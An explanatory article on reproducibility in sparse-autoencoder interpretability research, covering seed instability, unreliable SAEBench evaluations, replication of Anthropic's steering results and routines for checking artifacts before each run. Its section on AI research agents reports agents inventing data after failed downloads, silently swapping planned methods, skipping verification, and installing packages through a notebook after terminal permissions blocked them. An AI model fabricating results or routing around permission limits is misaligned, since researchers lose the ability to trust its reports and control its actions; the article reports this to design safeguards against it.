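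Together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every SAE, so they weren't pure noise, but each SAE divided that part up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data, where they knew the true directions. When 20 of 100 directions lay in a single plane, SAEs recovered the plane but often not the individual directions in it. A claim about a group of latents may therefore replicate even when a claim about one of them doesn't. The artificial data shows that directions sharing a plane can produce unstable latents, but not that they account for every unstable latent in a real model.

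Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the SAEs' latents were stable, but their automatic descriptions could still score highly. Training on several seeds revealed the problem, which the descriptions alone would not have done.

### Why the most important latents can be the least repeatable

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models, the latents that matter most to the subject model were less stable than others. They ranked the latents of a GPT-2 SAE by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

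They trace this to a few very large activation values, which put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. If the activation is $(10, 0)$, one SAE might use a latent with direction $(1, 0)$ and value 10. Another might use two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with a value of about 8.33. Both reconstructions are exact, but neither of the second SAE's latents matches the first SAE's, because each has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with it.

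Removing one latent from the second SAE leaves $(5, -6.67)$. The original activation's second coordinate is 0, so the model receives a large error in that direction. The removed latent looks important because it had been cancelling this error from the other latent. An L1 penalty discourages this arrangement because the activation values add up to 16.7 instead of 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

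This is consistent with the result that stable latents account for most of the effect. The latents that divide up the dominant direction are only about 1% of those in use, so they hardly affect a comparison of large random groups. But they matter a great deal when researchers pick the top few latents for closer study, as they commonly do.

The effect depends on the subject model. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, 87% of the top 50 latents had a match for Gemma 2 2B and 92% for Gemma 2 9B. If a model is affected, users of its SAE can leave out the latents that partly align with the first principal component before ranking the rest. Delisle and Tan found that this works without retraining the SAE.

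The same large values can make variance explained misleading. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Reproducing a published figure of 99.96% would confirm that the SAE had loaded correctly, but it would be little evidence of how well the SAE captures the rest of the activation.

Few publishers release the same SAE with several seeds, so checking a latent's stability usually means training another SAE. This is practical for a small model but often not for a large one. Looking for the latent in other released SAEs for the same layer takes less compute, but those SAEs may share a seed. If no second SAE is available, the researcher can limit the claim to "this SAE contains a latent that responds to X".

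### Whether a benchmark difference would repeat

Many papers claim that one SAE is better than another, and usually support this with scores from SAEBench. Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, tested six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

The first test ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, two single-run scores must differ by about

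$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The factor is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Evaluation | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes: classify text with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretation: predict activity from a description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
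| Sparse probing: classify text with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SCR trains a deliberately biased classifier, for example on data where all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the evaluator removes the latents most associated with gender. TPP removes the latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether this harms recognition of that class more than of others. For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score. If a paper reports from a single run that its SAE scores 0.05 higher, a failure to reproduce the improvement would not be surprising.

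Low noise isn't enough, so Chanin also followed four SAEs through training. With 500 latents, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. A further test compared four similar variants of one architecture, with three training seeds each. On several evaluations, including SCR with 10 latents, each seed gave a different winner, so a researcher who trained each variant once and then repeated the experiment with a new seed would probably get a different winner.

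The last test used artificial data from SynthSAEBench, whose 16,384 true directions are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores tracked the match fairly well, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 on features the SAEs were large enough to learn. The correlation was −0.03 for TPP with 10 latents and −0.64 for SCR with 500 latents, so SAEs that matched the true directions more closely tended to score lower on that SCR test. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

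Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all, and the evidence against them is strong because they fail on both real and artificial activations. There is weaker support for the other evaluations. Chanin couldn't test automatic interpretation on the artificial data because it needs real text, and an evaluation that works on artificial data could still fail on a language model.

### Replicating Anthropic's results on an open model

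Outsiders can't reproduce some findings because they can't download the models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. It reported that many latents correspond to concepts people recognise, and that raising a latent's value steers the model. For example, when it raised a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model's advice for getting to a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

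Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to replicate the main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. To say that a latent represents a concept, they required that it activate reliably when the concept appears in the text and that changing the latent also change the concept's role in the output. An automatic description covers only the first requirement, because the describing model is given the texts that activate the latent but not the effect of changing it.

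The basic results replicated. Ronge and colleagues found latents with recognisable meanings and could steer the model with them, but steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength and the context. Some latents activated in unexpected ways, like the one in the title, and latents with related themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that current methods often aren't reliable enough for safety-critical uses, and that researchers should work harder on predicting and controlling what models output.

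The replication by Ronge and colleagues can't show that the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet behave the same way, because the subject model, the SAEs and their training data all differ from the original. To apply their results to Anthropic's work, Ronge and colleagues assume that different models develop similar features. If steering is fragile in Llama, the cause could be the smaller model, the particular SAEs or the method in general.

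Seed dependence makes the assumption harder to rely on. Paulo and Belrose found only 30% overlap between two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B. If SAEs for the newer model vary as much, a poorly behaved coffee latent may be partly an accident of one training run. "Coffee" and "coffin" also begin with the same four letters, and unstable latents typically respond to fragments of words. A second SAE for the same layer could show whether this latent is unstable.

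The replication is more informative about public artifacts. A researcher who plans to steer Llama 3.1 8B with one of these SAEs should expect to tune the layer and strength for each latent, and should test on prompts not used for tuning.

### Proposals for organised checking

Corrections and failed replications are often hard to find. The explanation for the poor scores of the GPT-2 Small SAEs, for example, was in the comments under a forum post. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field needs a permanent place for this material. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same neural network mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods too different for a direct comparison.

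Lan and colleagues propose "continuous reviewing", in which researchers could add reproductions, negative results and criticism to a shared platform at any time after publication. Guidelines would develop from the practices that prove useful there. The platform would also track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could see which later claims are in doubt when an early result fails. This could especially help users of released artifacts, because one faulty SAE can affect many papers. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be of little use unless many researchers took part.

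Second Look Research repeats published AI safety experiments itself and releases the code. It ran a fellowship for this work in summer 2026. Many of its more interesting results came from running old experiments on newer models. For example, it found that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5. Such experiments are relatively easy to repeat because they need only the model's text. An interpretability experiment on a new model also needs access to the model's activations, and usually a new SAE or direction vector.

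Replication also does little for a researcher's career, since some people who hire in AI safety don't regard it as strong evidence of research skill. A dedicated organisation can pay for replications that individuals have little reason to do. But it has to choose which papers to replicate, and it is unlikely to prioritise an SAE that only a few projects use.

Shared standards would make both approaches easier. If every paper reported its seeds, versions and uncertainty in the same way, a reviewer could compare results without first working out what each team had done. Standards would also help newcomers, who may not know to test a method on a random model. Automated checking would become more reliable too, because MechEvalAgent was least consistent where its checklist was ambiguous.

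The main risk is that a standard becomes fixed before anyone knows whether it measures the right thing. SAEBench was already the usual way to compare SAEs when Chanin found that two of its evaluations could give higher scores to worse SAEs. If conferences had required those scores, researchers would have had a reason to optimise for them. Checklists can also give false confidence, as Lan and colleagues themselves warn. They want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision and only one part of judging a study.

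These objections apply mainly to standards for what counts as a good result. Rules about what to record are much less risky, because a commit hash or a list of seeds remains useful even if researchers change their minds about benchmarks. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, MIAME, which specifies the minimum information to report about a gene-expression experiment. An equivalent for interpretability could require the exact versions of all artifacts, the number of seeds and a working script for each main result, without setting a minimum score for any SAE.

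## Repeating the checks before each run

A check at the start of a project shows that the setup was right on that day. Over the following months, people move to new machines, upgrade packages and copy each other's scripts. Any of these can change something the first check covered, often without causing an error message.

A new machine has no downloaded files, so a script that loads by name fetches the newest commit, while the old machine may keep using an earlier one. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the library checks the server for the latest version before a download but uses the files already on disk if the request times out. A slow connection on one machine can therefore leave two machines running different versions of the same SAE.

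Package upgrades can be just as hard to notice. According to the SAELens (2025) release notes, version 6.12.3 fixed how the package converts older TopK SAEs when loading them. It came out on 26 September 2025, 27 minutes after version 6.12.2. Two people who installed SAELens that morning could have got different latents from the same SAE file, even though its commit hash and checksum were identical for both.

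A colleague may also copy the loading line without the commit hash, and the Hugging Face account name in that line may no longer belong to the original publisher. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register an account name after its owner deletes the account. SAELens can load an SAE in its own format from any Hugging Face repository, so an SAE that a stranger uploaded under the old name could load normally.

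An author's correction may not change any file. For example, the 128-token limit of the GPT-2 Small SAEs became known through comments under the release post, so a user who only compared commit hashes and checksums before each run would have missed it.

### The routine

No interpretability library or team seems to have published a complete routine for repeated checks. The routine below is a recommendation, though some of its steps have precedents in published work.

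1. Compare the environment with the manifest, including package versions, numerical precision and GPU type. If anything differs and nobody planned the change, stop.
2. Look upstream, unless somebody has done so in the past week. Compare each repository's newest commit hash with the one from the last look, and check for new issues and errata. If a change could affect the results, stop and decide which version to use.
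3. Load every file at its recorded commit. If any of them fails to load, stop.
4. Run the subject model and the artifact on a few saved texts. If the results differ from the saved ones by more than the tolerance, stop.
5. Save the manifest's checksum with the output and start the run.

In step 2, a new commit is often an edit to the model card, which the user can read and note in the manifest. Errata are more scattered and can appear in the repository's discussions, the loader's issues and release notes, a newer version of the paper, or the comments under a forum post.

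Step 4 needs reference results, which the user should save when the artifact passes the full tests against its published numbers. The texts saved for these results should resemble the experiment's. One should be as long as the longest text in the experiment, and if the experiment uses conversations, one should go through the chat template. Repeating the test that puts the original activations back unchanged also helps. When Deshpande did this, all the model's output scores matched exactly.

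The saved results can contain an error too. If the user saved them with a version of SAELens that converted the SAE wrongly, the same wrong conversion passes step 4 every time. The user would learn of the problem from the release notes, so the routine needs both steps.

*Agon* (2026), a paper on an automated research system, describes analyses that mixed data from different versions of a protocol and gave numbers that were "internally consistent and factually wrong". Step 5 prevents this mistake, which is hard to undo. If each output file contains the checksum of its manifest, the analysis script can check that the checksums match before combining the files.

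Once the files are on disk, the user can also stop the library from fetching anything during the run. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* explains that when HF_HUB_OFFLINE is set, the library makes no network calls and uses only cached files. The script should still specify the commit hash, because the cache may hold several versions.

The costs in the next table are rough estimates, not measurements, for one SAE and a subject model with a few billion parameters.

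| Check | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Package versions, precision and GPU type | Every run | Under a second |
| Saved texts | Every run | A few seconds once the model has loaded |
| Newest commit hashes | Weekly | A few seconds |
| Issues and errata | Weekly for new entries, in full before publication | A few minutes, or up to half an hour in full |
| Checksums of all files | After a new download or a move to another machine | About a minute |
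| Full tests against published numbers | After a change to the model, artifact or loader, and before publication | An hour or two |
| Main experiment from a clean installation | Before publication | The length of the experiment, plus a few hours |

The steps for every run are automatic and add only seconds. The expensive checks belong after a change or before publication.

### Why a failed load should stop the run

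In the study by Bai and colleagues, a project on circuits related to a model's uncertainty changed its subject model without explanation. The human judges took the change for a research decision, but MechEvalAgent traced it to a loading error. The code switched to GPT-2 Medium automatically, and only if the intended model failed to load.

Bai and colleagues consider MechEvalAgent's account more accurate, and it is, but the judges had noticed a real problem. Whether the switch was a choice or an accident, the results were about GPT-2 Medium. Code like the following has the same effect:

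```python
try:
    model = load(INTENDED_MODEL)
except Exception:
    model = load("gpt2-medium")   # the run continues with another model
```

This script may use different models on different machines, because it switches to a second model if the first fails to load. Even an expired password or a full disk can cause that failure. If the script uses an SAE, the switch would probably cause an error, because GPT-2 Medium's activations have 1,024 coordinates and GPT-2 Small's have 768. A script that searches for a circuit or computes a new direction vector would not hit this mismatch, and layer 8 exists in both models, so it would run on either one.

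The simplest remedy is to delete the fallback, so that the error ends the run. A trivial fault can then waste a night of computing, but this is less likely if the script loads everything before it starts the main computation, because most such failures then happen in the first few minutes, while somebody is still watching.

Some published code already works this way. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry*, part of a document-search package, a function looks up the fixed version of each model and by default raises an error if there is none. If the user has turned this strict mode off, the function instead logs a warning and lets the loader use the main branch. This is a reasonable compromise for interpretability code too, since a demonstration may need the fallback, but an experiment should use it only if somebody asks for it.

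The same principle applies to missing results. Deshpande compared two types of SAE on 113 labelled tasks, with several settings and random seeds. The evaluation failed if any combination was missing or extra. Without this check, an SAE's average score would rise if its hardest tasks failed to load.

### AI agents that write names from memory

AI research agents make these checks more important, because they often write package versions, repository names and function calls from memory. *EXP-Bench* (2025) tested agents on experiments from published papers and attributed 29.38% of execution failures to faulty environments or dependencies and 23.84% to problems in scripts, such as unrecognised model names and missing checkpoint files.

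*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) classifies nonexistent libraries, functions and parameters as "library hallucinations". These usually cause an error as soon as the code runs. A name that exists but refers to an outdated version is more dangerous, because the code may run without an error.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper. When told to search for the latest version of a library, the coding agent instead installed a version it apparently remembered. It also kept using an outdated command for making files available on a cloud service, even though its instructions included newer documentation. Trehan and Chopra added instructions and documentation for specific libraries, but after an error the agent would often blame the imports and return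 to the versions it remembered. In an SAE project, an agent that did this could reinstall an old version of SAELens and bring back a conversion error that the researcher had already dealt with.

Agents also tend to replace whatever fails. In one of Trehan and Chopra's attempts, training ran into time limits and the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports seeing agents invent data when they couldn't download a dataset or fix a bug. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, recommends treating a crash as a bug to investigate and fix, not as a reason to abandon the method.

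Trehan and Chopra's evidence comes from a few projects with 2025 models, and newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes. But agents still often skip checks. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers. The most common agent error, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Lack of computing time doesn't explain this well, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The rate may be lower for the strongest models of the time, which weren't among the four agents.

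Instructions alone are therefore a weak safeguard. A better one, again a recommendation, is to give the agent a single loading function that accepts only the names and commits in the manifest, and to keep the manifest where the agent can't edit it. The version check should run in the same process as the experiment. Goodfire saw agents install packages through a notebook when their permissions blocked them from doing so in the terminal, so a check in a separate process could miss such a change.

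Goodfire also uses a second agent as a critic during or after an experiment. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. A critic can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, such as invented data, but it can be wrong. Comparing two commit hashes is more reliable and takes almost no time.

### Choosing between the old version and a corrected one

When a publisher corrects an artifact, a researcher in the middle of a project can keep the old version so that new results stay comparable with earlier ones, but any error in it remains. Switching to the new version removes the error, but a difference from earlier results may then come from the update.

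Running both versions on the same inputs separates the two effects. Suppose a researcher studies whether fine-tuning makes a latent for refusals active on more responses. With the old SAE, the latent was active on 12% of the original model's responses. The publisher then released a corrected SAE, and with that one the latent was active on 19% of the fine-tuned model's responses. Fine-tuning seems to have added 7 percentage points. The missing combinations, with invented numbers, show otherwise:

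| | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE | 12% | 14% | +2 points |
| Corrected SAE | 17% | 19% | +2 points |
| Effect of the update | +5 points | +5 points | |

If $y$ is the share of responses on which the latent is active, the apparent effect is the sum of two differences:

$$y_{new,\,tuned} - y_{old,\,orig} = \underbrace{(y_{new,\,orig} - y_{old,\,orig})}_{\text{update: } 5} + \underbrace{(y_{new,\,tuned} - y_{new,\,orig})}_{\text{fine-tuning: } 2}$$

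Fine-tuning accounts for only 2 of the 7 points. Each model's responses must be the same for both SAEs, because new responses would add a third difference. The researcher should also change only the SAE. If the correction is in the loader, upgrading it can also upgrade other packages, so it is safer to install the new loader alone.

The two versions may also lead to different findings. If the corrected SAE gave 25% for the fine-tuned model, the effect of fine-tuning would be 8 points with the new version and 2 with the old one. The corrected figure is the better estimate if the publisher's explanation accounts for the gap. Otherwise, the researcher needs evidence that doesn't depend on either SAE, such as a count of refusals in the responses.

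This comparison assumes that the latent is the same in both versions, which holds for a loader fix or a change in settings. If the publisher retrained the SAE, the researcher first has to look for a matching latent, as with SAEs trained with different seeds, and there may not be one.

Which version should supply the main result depends on the reason for the change. The following choices are recommendations:

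| Upstream change | Main result | Use of the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Card edit that doesn't affect use | Current version | None |
| Correction of an error that affects the experiment | Corrected version | Comparison with earlier results |
| Retrained or extended SAE, with no known error in the old one | Old version until the project ends | Test of whether the finding holds |
| Erratum that limits where the artifact works | Same files, within the new limits | None |

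The researcher should choose a version before seeing both sets of results, because they may be tempted to prefer the one with the larger effect. When testing how SAEs affect a model's predictions, Deshpande similarly fixed the metric, sample size and margin for success before opening the test data.

A paper should then give both commit hashes or package versions, the reason for the change, and the effect measured with each version. In the invented example, two sentences are enough: "The publisher corrected the SAE during this study. Fine-tuning raised the latent's activity by 2 points with both versions, but the correction raised it by 5 points." Readers who used the old SAE can judge how much the correction matters for their own results.

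### The smallest check worth keeping

Reading errata before every quick test would waste time. Researchers may object that all these checks are too much for exploratory work, where most experiments lead nowhere, and Goodfire's experience partly supports them. Goodfire found that human checking is the main bottleneck when agents run many experiments, but also that unreviewed results do little harm, because researchers can carry on with related questions in the meantime.

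But a result can only wait for review if somebody can later establish what produced it. Three habits are enough for that, and they are cheap: load at a commit hash, remove fallbacks, and compare two numbers on one saved text. For an SAE, the numbers could be the spliced loss and the value of the latent under study:

```python
loss, value = run_test(SAVED_TEXT)
if not (abs(loss - 3.412) < 0.002 and abs(value - 7.85) < 0.05):
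    raise RuntimeError("The setup has changed since the reference run")
```

The values here are invented, and the tolerances should come from repeated runs on the user's own machines. Most changes to the setup will change the spliced loss, and checking the latent's value catches scaling errors that cancel out in the reconstruction. For a direction vector, the equivalent checks would be the vector's length and the projection of one saved text onto it.

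This check takes five seconds per run, so a researcher who starts 20 experiments a day spends less than two minutes a day on it. The full routine can wait until a result is about to go into a paper or a colleague wants to build on it.
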